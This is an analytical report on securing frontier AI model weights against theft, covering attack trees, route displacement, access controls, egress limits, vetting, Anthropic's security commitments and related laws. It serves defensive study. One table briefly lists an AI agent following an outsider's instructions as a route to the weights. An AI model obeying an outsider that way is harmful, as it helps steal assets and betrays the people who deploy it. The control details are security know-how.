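The logins and the two-person rule each make their own step ten times less likely, but the logins only about halve the chance of theft, while the two-person rule divides it by ten. The logins do less because an outsider who can't deceive anyone still has three other ways of gaining an employee's authority. Even perfect logins would leave a 4.2% chance of theft. Every route needs both B and C, so making either less likely reduces the chance of theft by the same factor. The limit on outgoing data does less than the two-person rule only because the example gives it a fourfold effect instead of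 a tenfold one.

The list of minimal attacks shows the same thing without any numbers. There are four:

1. Deceived login, B and C
2. Compromised device, B and C
3. Recruited insider, B and C
4. Planted insider, B and C

B and C are each in all four attacks, so blocking either one leaves no route in the tree, which makes each a cut by itself. To rely on A instead, a lab would have to block all four branches. Real controls rarely block a step completely, so the table still shows some risk after each one.

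With the invented figures, hardened logins leave 52% of the original risk, so a control on B or C does better if it cuts the chance of its own step by more than about half. A lab can judge that much more easily than it can estimate the exact chance of each step. But the threshold depends on the other branches of A. If the compromised device and the recruited and planted insiders each had a 1% chance, hardened logins would remove about 82% of the risk, and the two-person rule would have to be very reliable to beat them. The case for controls on B and C is strongest when the outsider has several good ways in.

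### When the outsider changes route

The calculation so far assumes an outsider who tries everything. A more careful one might choose the single best route, since each failed attempt can alert the lab. With the original figures, the four routes have these chances of success:

- deceived login: 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%
- compromised device: 3%
- recruited insider: 1%
- planted insider: 0.4%

The outsider would choose deception. If the lab hardens its logins, deception's success rate falls from 6% to 0.6%, and the outsider switches to compromising a device, which succeeds 3% of the time. This switch is called displacement. Because of it, the lab's overall risk only halves, though an analyst who tracked only deception would report a tenfold improvement.

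Suppose the lab also makes devices ten times harder to compromise. The outsider's best route is now to recruit an insider, with a 1% chance of success. If the lab also makes recruitment ten times less likely to succeed, the best route is again deception, at 0.6%. The lab therefore needs three tenfold improvements under A to reduce the outsider's best chance from 6% to 0.6%. One tenfold improvement in B achieves the same reduction because all four routes need B, so the outsider gains nothing by switching.

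The order of these switches also affects employees, because once logins and devices are secure, an attacker's best remaining routes are to recruit staff or plant them. Security that covers only computers may put employees in more danger, as the pay raise may in Schneier's safe example.

Nobody knows how often real attackers would switch in this way, but RAND's scores suggest who could. Bribery, extortion and planting an employee all score 1 for OC1 and OC2 attackers, so hardened logins leave these attackers with few promising ways to work through people. Unpatched software flaws would still be an option, with scores of 3 and 4. For an OC4 operation, bribery and extortion score 4 and planting an employee scores 3. Better logins therefore probably remove more of the risk from weak attackers than from states, which can wait and try something else.

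Switching routes also takes time. An outsider who has spent months preparing a deception may not have anyone ready to apply for a job, so a control that only forces a change of route can still delay the theft. The tree doesn't represent time, so it can't show this delay.

### When one step makes another easier

The figures also rest on the assumption that how the outsider gains an employee's authority does not affect the later steps. This is unlikely, because a recruited insider may know which transfers trigger an alarm, and a planted one has time to find out.

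Suppose that recruited and planted insiders get the copy out unnoticed 80% of the time, while an outsider with only a deceived login or a compromised device still manages it 40% of the time (again, all invented). The chance that the outsider has at least one knowing insider is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. The chance of having only a login or a device is 44.6% − 6.9%, or 37.7%. The chance of theft is therefore:

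0.5 × (0.069 × 0.8 + 0.377 × 0.4) = 10.3%

The total chance of theft rises only from 8.9% to 10.3%, but the share of thefts involving knowing insiders rises from 15% to about 27%. If the lab hardens its logins, the chance of theft falls to 6.0%, and knowing insiders are involved in nearly half of the remaining thefts.

The choice of control on C now matters more. Suppose the lab improves its alarms so that an outsider without inside help gets the copy out only 10% of the time, but insiders who know the alarms still succeed 80% of the time. The chance of theft falls to 4.6%, about what hardened logins achieved in the first comparison. A limit on outgoing data that works equally well against people who know about it would cut the chance to 2.2%. Better alarms could also lead an outsider who picks one route to switch from deception to recruiting an insider, because the chance of theft by deception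 would fall to 1.5%, below the 2% for recruitment.

B can depend on A as well. The 50% in the example could describe a lab where half the employees can read the weights alone. An outsider who gains the authority of two employees has two chances of finding one with enough access, which raises the chance of theft from 8.9% to 9.6%. If the outsider could find out who has access and approached only those people, B would be certain, and the chance of theft would be 17.8%. Planted insiders come closest to this certainty because they can choose which jobs to apply for.

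An analyst can handle these cases by splitting the tree and giving B and C separate figures under each branch of A, but this makes the tree longer and adds more numbers to guess. It is simpler to ask whether each control would still work against an employee who knew all about it and wanted to get around it. If a control would fail, the analyst should leave its benefit out of the routes that involve recruited or planted insiders, then see whether it is still worth having.

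### Checking the tree against real cases

The recorded cases at AI labs and neighbouring companies are a first test of whether the tree is complete. Two fit easily. The malicious emails sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024 belong under the compromised device branch, and the people who applied for jobs at Anthropic with false identities belong under the planted insider branch.

A needs a fifth branch for an employee who acts unprompted, as Linwei Ding did in his thefts at Google and as many spies did when they volunteered. Giving this branch an invented 5% chance raises the total only from 8.9% to 9.5%. The branch also requires steps B and C, so controls on those steps cover it.

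The recorder found at OpenAI is outside the tree because, according to the Associated Press, the alleged target was talk about the company's technology rather than files. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls make sense for the meeting room, but tighter file permissions would not have kept a recorder out of it.

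The small tree also leaves out the dossiers on Palantir employees, but for a different reason. Like RAND's catalogue, it covers only techniques that directly advance an attacker towards the weights, and collecting information about someone's family is preparation for a later step. Leaving this out removes an early sign that somebody is planning a theft, though not a route to the weights.

The leak of an older Mistral model by a customer's employee reveals the most serious gap. RAND also cites the 2023 leak of a language model that Meta had shared with outside researchers. In both cases, people outside the developer already had the weights, so controls inside the lab wouldn't have stopped the leak.

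### Routes that go around the cuts

RAND's categories show further gaps. A supplier may have access to the lab's systems, and an outsider can deceive or recruit the supplier's employees instead of the lab's. One of RAND's examples is the breach of the US government's personnel office, in which attackers used a login stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of background-check records.

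Former employees are a serious risk for research ideas, but they belong in this tree only if their logins still work or they left with a copy of the weights. In the second case, the theft had already happened by the time they left.

Leverage over the company is harder to fit into the tree. An investor might promote a partnership that gives another organization legitimate access, or a funder might use a financial or legal hold over the company to demand it, and the company may never realize that a hostile state is behind the arrangement. RAND separately lists cases where the company's leaders knowingly agree to give access, often in secret. These routes replace A, B and C together. The company approves the transfer, so the second person signs off on it and nobody treats the outgoing data as suspicious.

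| Missing route | Where it joins the tree | Would controls on B stop it? | Would controls on C stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who acts unprompted | Under A | Yes | Yes |
| Former employee with a working login | Under A | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier with access to the lab's systems | Under A | Only if they cover suppliers' accounts | Yes, if the data leaves through the lab's systems |
| AI agent that follows an outsider's instructions | Under A | Only if they cover agents | Yes |
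| Customer or partner that holds its own copy | Separate from A, B and C | No | No |
| Leverage over the company, or approval by its leaders | Separate from A, B and C | No | No |

(A "yes" means that the control works as intended, which is never certain.)

On the first four routes, a lab can partly protect itself against techniques it hasn't thought of. However many branches are missing from A, the chance that the outsider gains an employee's authority can't exceed 100%, so if the steps are independent, the chance of theft by these routes can't exceed B × C, which is 20% with the original figures. Hardened logins don't change that ceiling. Two-person authorization lowers it to 2%, and the limit on outgoing data lowers it to 5%. This protection doesn't require a complete list of the ways to deceive or recruit people, but the lab does need to know that B and C apply to every account.

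Routes separate from A, B and C have no such ceiling. Suppose a partner's copy has a 3% chance of leaking (an invented figure, like the rest), independently of everything else. The total chance of losing the weights is then 11.7% with no controls and 3.9% with two-person authorization. The rule cuts the risk to a third instead of a tenth, and most of the remaining risk comes from a route missing from the original tree. An analyst who finds a very small number at the root should therefore check who else has a copy.

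RAND scores suppliers, leverage and approval by the company's leaders at most 2 for attackers up to OC3, but the scores reach 3 for OC4 and 4 or 5 for OC5. A lab that mainly fears criminals therefore loses relatively little by leaving them out of the tree, but a lab that wants to withstand a state can't treat the small tree as a summary of its risks.

A lab can roughly estimate how many routes its attack tree is missing by having two teams draw trees separately and comparing them. In an invented example, one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 24, and 16 are in both lists. The second team found 16 of the first team's 20 routes, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all routes, the total is 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30. The teams found 28 between them, so about two are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

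The estimate is probably too low, because some routes are hard for everyone to think of and colleagues tend to overlook the same ones. The estimate is better if one team includes people from outside the lab or people who do very different jobs. The overlap between RAND's two catalogues can't be used this way, because the second study started from the first one's list.

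## Which access controls still hold when an employee has been deceived or recruited?

Stronger login checks can keep out someone who has tricked an employee, but they don't stop an employee who has agreed to help, because that employee logs in legitimately and then misuses the access. The controls that work against both are limits on what any one account can do with the weights.

| Control | Deceived employee | Recruited or planted employee | Main cost |
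|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops most theft of logins | No effect | Replacing lost keys safely |
| Fewer people with access | Fewer to deceive | Fewer to recruit | Work waits for a small group |
| Temporary access | A stolen login is often useless | Leaves a record, but little more | Delays, worst in emergencies |
| Interface that doesn't release the weights | Strong | Strong, unless the employee can change the interface | Some research becomes difficult |
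| Two-person authorization | Strong if the approver checks independently | The same | A second person's time |
| Egress limit | Strong over a network | Strong over a network | May block legitimate traffic |
| Confidential computing | Strong against a stolen administrator account | Strong, unless the employee can get new code approved | Specialised, immature hardware |

These ratings are judgements based on how each control works. Hardly any of the controls have published tests against insiders at an AI lab.

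### Logins that a false site can't reuse

If an employee types a password and a six-digit code from a phone into a false login page, the outsider running the page can enter both on the real site seconds later. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, gives the outsider nothing that works on the real site. When the employee registers the key with a site, the key creates two linked numbers, gives one to the site and keeps the other secret. At each login the site sends a new challenge, the browser adds the address of the page the employee is on, and the key signs both with its secret number. The real site rejects the signature if the address is not its own.

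Google made these keys compulsory for its staff in early 2017. The company told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. This is Google's own count and has no comparison group, but a company of that size gets a lot of phishing, so luck is unlikely to explain a year and a half without a loss.

A phishing campaign in July 2022 allows a rough comparison. At least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, got text messages that linked to a copy of its login page. Cloudflare reported that three of them entered their passwords, but that the attackers still couldn't get in because every login also needed a hardware key. Similar messages to staff at Twilio, a communications company, led to a breach, though the two companies differ in more than their logins. Three in 76 is about 4%, an ordinary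 failure rate by the standard of the phishing trials, so Cloudflare's staff were about as easy to deceive as anyone else's.

A key protects only the login. An outsider who controls the employee's computer can wait for the employee to log in and then work through the open session. RAND's SL2 measures reduce this risk by requiring the key again for every sensitive action, or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since its last use. An outsider might also persuade the IT desk to register a new key, so the lab needs to check replacements as strictly as logins. Programs that log in to other programs can't touch a key, so their passwords need separate protection.

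Security keys are cheap, so a lab has little reason to go without them. But a recruited or planted employee has a key too.

### Fewer people with access

At SL2, RAND still lets the whole relevant development team have access to the weights. At SL3 it suggests a separate cap for each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out
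- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- 20 people may make copies

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far a lab should cut the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure without an aggressive cut, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut wouldn't be necessary, feasible or justified. RAND doesn't pick a side but points out that a lab can ease the conflict by giving most people a more restricted kind of access.

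An invented example supports RAND's claim. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance of winning over or deceiving any given employee. If 20 people can each copy the weights alone, the outsider has a 33% chance of compromising at least one of them, by the formula used for phishing. Suppose instead that 200 people can use the weights, but only through an interface that blocks 95% of attempts to copy them. The chance of theft is about 5% if the interface either stops everyone or stops no one, and 18% if each compromised person gets a separate chance to get past it. Both are below 33%, even though ten times as many people have access.

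So the number of people with access matters most when each of them can act alone. Cutting the list helps less if a lab already has good interfaces, and it isn't enough to make a lab safe without them. The formula also leaves out a disadvantage of small groups, which is that if outsiders can find out who is on a list of 20, they can concentrate their effort on those people.

### Access that expires

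Employees with permanent access to the weights don't use it most of the time, but anyone who steals their login can use it at any hour. Under temporary access, employees request permission when they need the weights, and it expires automatically. RAND includes this control in SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working version, in which an employee must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval to gain access for a limited period.

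Suppose that 50 people each need the weights for four hours a week (invented figures). Permanent access lets all 50 accounts open the weights at any moment, while temporary access lets only 1.2 do so on average, because four hours is 2.4% of a week. Under temporary access, an outsider who steals one login at random has only a 2.4% chance of being able to open the weights immediately. But an outsider who keeps control of the account for a week will probably still have it when the employee next gets permission. Temporary access therefore protects a lab much more if it discovers stolen accounts within hours rather than weeks.

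Granting access only on request does little against a recruited employee, who can ask for it. The request at least leaves a record, and the employee has to invent a reason that will hold up if somebody checks later. The control becomes a problem when a training run fails at three in the morning and nobody is awake to grant access. Labs will want an emergency override for such cases, which gives attackers another way in.

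### Using the weights without copying them

Most people who work with a model need to use it but don't need its files. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends removing direct read access to the weights, even for authorized users, and putting software between those users and the weights.

The most restrictive access control is to offer only a few fixed functions. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers who fine-tune a model can send inputs forward through it and send corrections back, without seeing the numbers in between. The security team has to check that nobody could use these functions to recover the weights piece by piece. An interface that returned one weight on request would fail the check, since someone could repeat the request until they had all the weights.

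A second method lets approved researchers run any code on a secure server but limits how much data comes out. In one of RAND's examples, the server accepts unlimited code and data but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Another gives each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. For work that fits neither method, RAND suggests an isolated room. Engineers there can do whatever they want with the weights, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic storage in or out.

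A lab that uses quotas should cap total output as well as each person's share. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights each year, but 50 accounts that each use a gigabyte a month would send out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. Under this quota, a single recruited researcher would need more than 80 years to take out a terabyte, but an outsider who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND advises labs to set their limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, the researcher would need about eight years and the outsider two months.

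These interfaces work against deceived, recruited and planted employees, because permission to use the weights no longer includes the ability to copy them. The exception is anyone who can change the interface, so RAND recommends keeping its code short and simple and requiring a security review and approval from at least two people for any change.

RAND notes that many existing workflows need full access to the weights, including those that use popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Restricting access would therefore make work harder for the people who check whether models are safe, among others. The isolated room is meant for them, but it is expensive and hard to extend to a large team.

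### A second person's approval

In July 2023, Anthropic argued that two-party control is necessary to secure advanced AI systems. Under its 2025 system, an employee who wants access to the weights needs authorization from someone else at the time of the request, so a single compromised account is not enough to gain access. In July 2026, the company listed two-party controls among the protections for its models.

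How much this helps depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose that an outsider can deceive each of two approvers with probability 0.3 (an invented figure). If their mistakes are independent, both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation ρ, the chance becomes

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both approvers are fooled is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, more than twice the 9% if they were independent. A correlation of 0.5 would result if half of the outsider's stories fooled either both approvers or neither, and the other half fooled each approver independently. The table extends this model to a third approver.

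| Correlation | Two approvers both fail | Three approvers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding a third approver lowers the risk only from 19.5% to 16.4%. Keeping two approvers but reducing the correlation to 0.1 lowers it to 11.1%. So a lab gains more from choosing a second approver who differs from the first than from adding a similar third. The second approver could come from another team, see the request in a separate system, and call the requester back on a known number.

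If an employee has been recruited, the outsider already has the help of one of the two people needed for approval. The control then depends on how often the other person refuses a plausible request from a colleague. Published measurements of this at a lab are hard to find, and there are reasons to doubt that approvers would refuse often enough. Nearly every request is honest, so they get little practice at refusing. An approver who spent ten minutes on each of 30 requests a day (again, invented figures) would need five hours, so it is tempting to approve requests without checking them. The approver could also be conspiring with the recruited employee.

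Delaying code changes helps in some of these cases. At SL4, RAND requires changes to the interface code to wait, for example for at least 24 hours, so that several people can see a change and block it. The delay is meant to stop an outsider who has taken over several employees' computers and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it used its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so if Claude both writes and reviews a change, a lab should count that as closer to one approver than two, at least for code that guards the weights.

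### Limits on outgoing data

A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it out takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and 9.3 days at ten megabits per second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compression shortens these times.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
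| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 figure) | 20 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years |

(The SL5 figure looks looser than the SL4 one for a model of this size, but at SL5 several people must also review anything that leaves the isolated network.)

An egress limit works by giving the lab time to notice a theft. If the lab has a 5% chance each day of discovering the transfer (an invented figure), a thief who needs 9.3 days finishes undetected 62% of the time. Tightening the limit tenfold, to one megabit per second, extends the transfer to 93 days. Because the thief must avoid detection every day, the chance of success falls to less than 1%, about 70 times lower than before.

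Knowing about the limit doesn't help a recruited employee much unless the employee can change it. A system administrator could raise a limit that exists only in software. RAND's SL4 measures therefore set the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster. They also ban phones, laptops and storage devices near the machines, since a network limit doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out.

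Experts argued more heatedly about egress limits than about most measures. Some told RAND that the limits are a very useful way to prevent theft and needn't interfere with legitimate work. Others said they are ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Each view makes sense for a different kind of machine. Take a hypothetical site that sends its customers a terabyte of text a day. If its yearly limit were 5% of the size of a one-terabyte model, or 50 gigabytes, it would reach that limit in 72 minutes. A limit high enough to serve the customers would be far too high to stop a thief, at least without other checks on what is leaving. A machine used only for research may need to send out little more than charts and test scores, so a tight limit would barely interfere with its work. RAND acknowledges that setting the right threshold needs more research.

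Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" in 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other measures. It reported that setting limits on outgoing data helped regardless of how tight they were, because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to problems. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being noticed, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks. The company has a reason to present its controls favourably, but this account is fairly modest.

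### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Someone with enough control over the machine can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't look into.

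RAND sets conditions for confidential computing to protect weights. The hardware must generate the decryption key itself and never release it. It must run only code that the lab has reviewed and signed in advance, and that code must output only the model's answers. Under these conditions, an outsider gains little by deceiving or recruiting an administrator, a technician or an employee of a cloud provider. The main remaining targets are the people who can get new code signed, and two-person authorization can help protect this step too.

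The experts who disagreed about caps and egress limits agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. But when RAND wrote in mid-2024, the technology was not ready for production, and the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. For SL5, RAND imagines a further step, a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but has no way to output them. RAND knew of no such device, and researchers who need to experiment freely couldn't do their work on one.

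### The dispute over Anthropic's 2025 standard

In its 2025 standard, Anthropic promised that it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, but excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders", defined in a footnote as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect. Before 14 May, according to the company's record of changes, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

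Two-party control applies to the same people the footnote excludes. Anthropic therefore had a control against a recruited employee with access to the weights, but didn't claim it would hold.

The public argument was about cloud providers rather than lab staff. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably in breach of its published security standard, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a corporate espionage team could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. He thought such a theft unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, but he objected that Anthropic should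 meet its commitment as written.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the standard to all its cloud environments without exceptions. Habryka reports that Clinton later cited the May change as the answer to the complaint. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the standard's scope because "insider" can include people at partner companies who have authorized access. Habryka answered that nobody outside Anthropic read the word that way, and estimated that this reading would expand the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. He was unsure, though, why the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead of access to the weights, and promised to push for clearer wording.

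Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no Amazon employee can reach a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with physical access to servers have a long history of defeating such protections, and that a paper by Anthropic itself on confidential computing describes safeguards that most data centres lack.

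Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends mainly on what "insider" means, and the footnote was too loosely worded to settle that. Everyone agreed that the standard excluded Anthropic employees with access to the weights. One commenter argued that because criminals commonly hack an employee and use that person's access, it is harder to claim strong protection against criminals if the excluded group includes much of the technical staff. Hardware keys and second approvals reduce that problem, but the commenter is right that a lab can't neatly separate outsiders from the insiders whose accounts they steal.

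### What labs promise now and what the law requires

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures are voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and the company's website still listed it as the latest version in December. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

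Anthropic plans to keep or improve its 2025 protections and to collect records of its AI development to look for worrying behaviour by insiders. The recommendations go much further. Once AI can replace a lab's researchers or dramatically speed up progress, they call for the lab to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, couldn't use that access to cause a catastrophe. They also call for security roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone, because if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be a fair description of the industry, but it means protection against a recruited employee with full access remains a goal that Anthropic hasn't committed to meeting.

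On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, partly for security reasons. Its chief executive said the delay could grow if the company wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. Anthropic has published a separate framework to comply with the law, and it covers the protection of weights. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a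 lab might have no duty under that rule to report a theft that it discovered but that had not hurt anyone.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about access. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models either way. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. The code's measures include limiting how many people can reach the weights through an unprotected interface, restricting how fast such interfaces can send out data, and using confidential computing where appropriate. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims. Neither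 the two state laws nor the code sets a maximum number of people with access or a maximum rate at which data may leave.

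## What can vetting, monitoring and support of staff add, and what do they cost?

Access controls limit what an account can do with the weights, whoever is using it. Through personnel measures, a lab can also vet applicants, watch staff for signs of trouble, close their accounts when they leave, and treat them well enough that few want to do harm. Some of these measures can stop an attack before an outsider has an account to misuse.

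Evidence that vetting, monitoring and support of staff work is scarce. Lang (2022) writes in *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* that understanding of some insider threats has improved but significant gaps remain. Lang works at PERSEREC, the research centre behind Herbig's study of American spies.

### RAND's measures, level by level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a detailed list of personnel measures for AI labs. The measures are meant to protect research ideas, and a lab adds them after it has met a suitable security level for its weights. The table shows the level at which the main measures appear. The last column is a judgement about how well each measure would also protect weights, and doesn't come from RAND.

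| Measure | Level for ideas | Value for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security training, departure procedures, protection for whistleblowers | 2 | Similar |
| Background checks on new staff in relevant roles | 3 | Similar |
| Monitoring of behaviour on computers, random spot checks | 3 | Higher, because copying weights moves far more data |
| Rules on foreign travel | 4 | Lower, though outsiders can still approach a traveller |
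| Duty to report relationships that could lead to coercion or a conflict of interest | 4 | Similar |
| Searches on leaving secure areas | 4 | High near the machines that hold the weights, low elsewhere |
| Compulsory holidays and job rotation | 4 | Similar or higher |
| Review of papers and social media posts | 4 | Low |
| Government clearance or an equivalent check | 5 | Similar, for people who can copy the weights |
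| Living on or next to the site | 5 | Low |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, often in a stricter form. For example, departure procedures appear at level 2, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call rigorous ones critical at level 3. For weights, the essential step is to close the departing employee's accounts and collect any devices. The lab can also review the person's recent downloads. Linwei Ding moved Google's documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so a review when he resigned might have revealed the theft but could not have undone it.

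Compulsory holidays put somebody else in the job for a while, and the stand-in may notice something the usual employee had hidden. They are well suited to protecting weights if the lab also limits the rate of outgoing data. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes 93 days to leave, so a thief who has to take two weeks off during that time must either stop the transfer or let it run while a colleague looks after the system.

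The strictest measures mostly protect ideas that staff carry in their heads, so a lab that mainly wants to protect weights has less reason to control what they publish or where they live. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

### What labs do now

Labs have recently been hiring former counterintelligence staff. Constantin, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own staff, and told the newspaper that it has strict vetting and insider-risk monitoring.

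Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article, cites counts by the job-data company Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic's recruitment for jobs countering insider threats rose from 14 positions in 2025 to 33 in 2026, and OpenAI's from 9 to 22. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an investigator with three years' experience, and it now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. A former Secret Service agent quoted in the article says the labs still can't find enough people. The hiring shows that the companies are worried and willing to spend money, but not that their staff have become harder for adversaries to recruit.

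Some of this work began late. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. One of the article's sources says that an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

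### Checks before and after hiring

An ordinary company checks an applicant's history and little else. Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers its American staff, says applicants may face one or more of three checks, depending on the job: confirmation of past employment and qualifications, a search of lists of people under sanctions or in prominent political positions, and a criminal record check. The company also uses identity documents to confirm who the applicant is. A privacy notice describes the information a company collects, so it may not fully describe how Anthropic vets people for its most sensitive jobs.

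A government clearance goes much further. Gekker and colleagues, who argue for adapting clearances to AI labs, say investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Applicants give fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. In some cases, lying is a crime as well as grounds for dismissal. Gekker and colleagues suggest labs could sponsor full clearances or borrow parts of the process, such as the check for links to foreign intelligence.

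Identity checks have the clearest purpose, because documents and an in-person meeting can expose a false identity. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the company's laptops running so that the operative can work on them from abroad. A lab can make this much harder by handing over each laptop in person, after comparing the new employee's face with the documents. These checks don't help against a planted insider who applies under a real name with a real degree.

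Gekker and colleagues also cite Ding's case as a sign that conventional checks may be inadequate. But Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the thefts began, so a clearance investigation in 2019 might well have found nothing. The case better supports another of their proposals, to repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly.

No published comparison seems to show how much a clearance reduces the risk from an employee. Gekker and colleagues argue their case without measuring the effect, and more than half of the recent American spies in Herbig's data held a clearance. A fair test would compare people with and without a clearance who have the same access.

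Even if thefts fell after a lab introduced clearances, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall was due to vetting. Some staff can't or won't get a clearance, so the rule also tends to reduce the number of people with access. Suppose 40 people can each copy the weights alone, and an outsider has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them (both figures are invented). The chance of recruiting at least one is 33%. Vetting that halved each person's chance would lower this to 18%, and so would cutting the list to 20 people without any extra vetting. Part of the benefit of clearances may therefore come from having fewer people with access, which a lab can achieve without asking staff about their finances.

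### Nationality and the loss of staff

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict certain ideas to people cleared under a single country's system, and would not routinely share them with foreign nationals on staff. This would be a drastic change for companies that recruit worldwide.

It would also raise legal problems if a lab did it without government backing. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most employers from discriminating by national origin, and immigration law limits their freedom to prefer citizens. There are exceptions, such as when another law or a government contract requires citizenship. A lab that follows a government order is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that treats its foreign engineers differently on its own initiative. Gekker and colleagues want governments to set clear legal criteria for which companies must vet their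 staff and how.

A fairer approach is to ask everyone with the same access the same questions, and to ask about debts and undisclosed foreign contacts instead of birthplace. This also avoids showing anyone trying to recruit an insider which employees the lab ignores. Questions about foreign contacts will still fall most heavily on people with families abroad. A lab can reduce the harm by treating honest answers as routine and offering help to employees whose relatives come under pressure.

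AsiaOne reports that, in the OpenAI recorder case, a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with the accused engineer and wanted to hire him for an AI start-up. A level 4 duty to report relationships would probably have covered this contact. But someone who intends to do harm can keep quiet, and an honest employee with a job offer from a rival may prefer to. The rule mainly helps people who want to tell the lab about an awkward relationship and need a normal way to do it.

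Gekker and colleagues warn that strict rules can also slow research, make a lab less attractive to talented staff and leave too much work depending on a few approved people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who disagreed sharply about measures of this sort, though mostly about whether the protection justified the burden. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and that it was burdensome.

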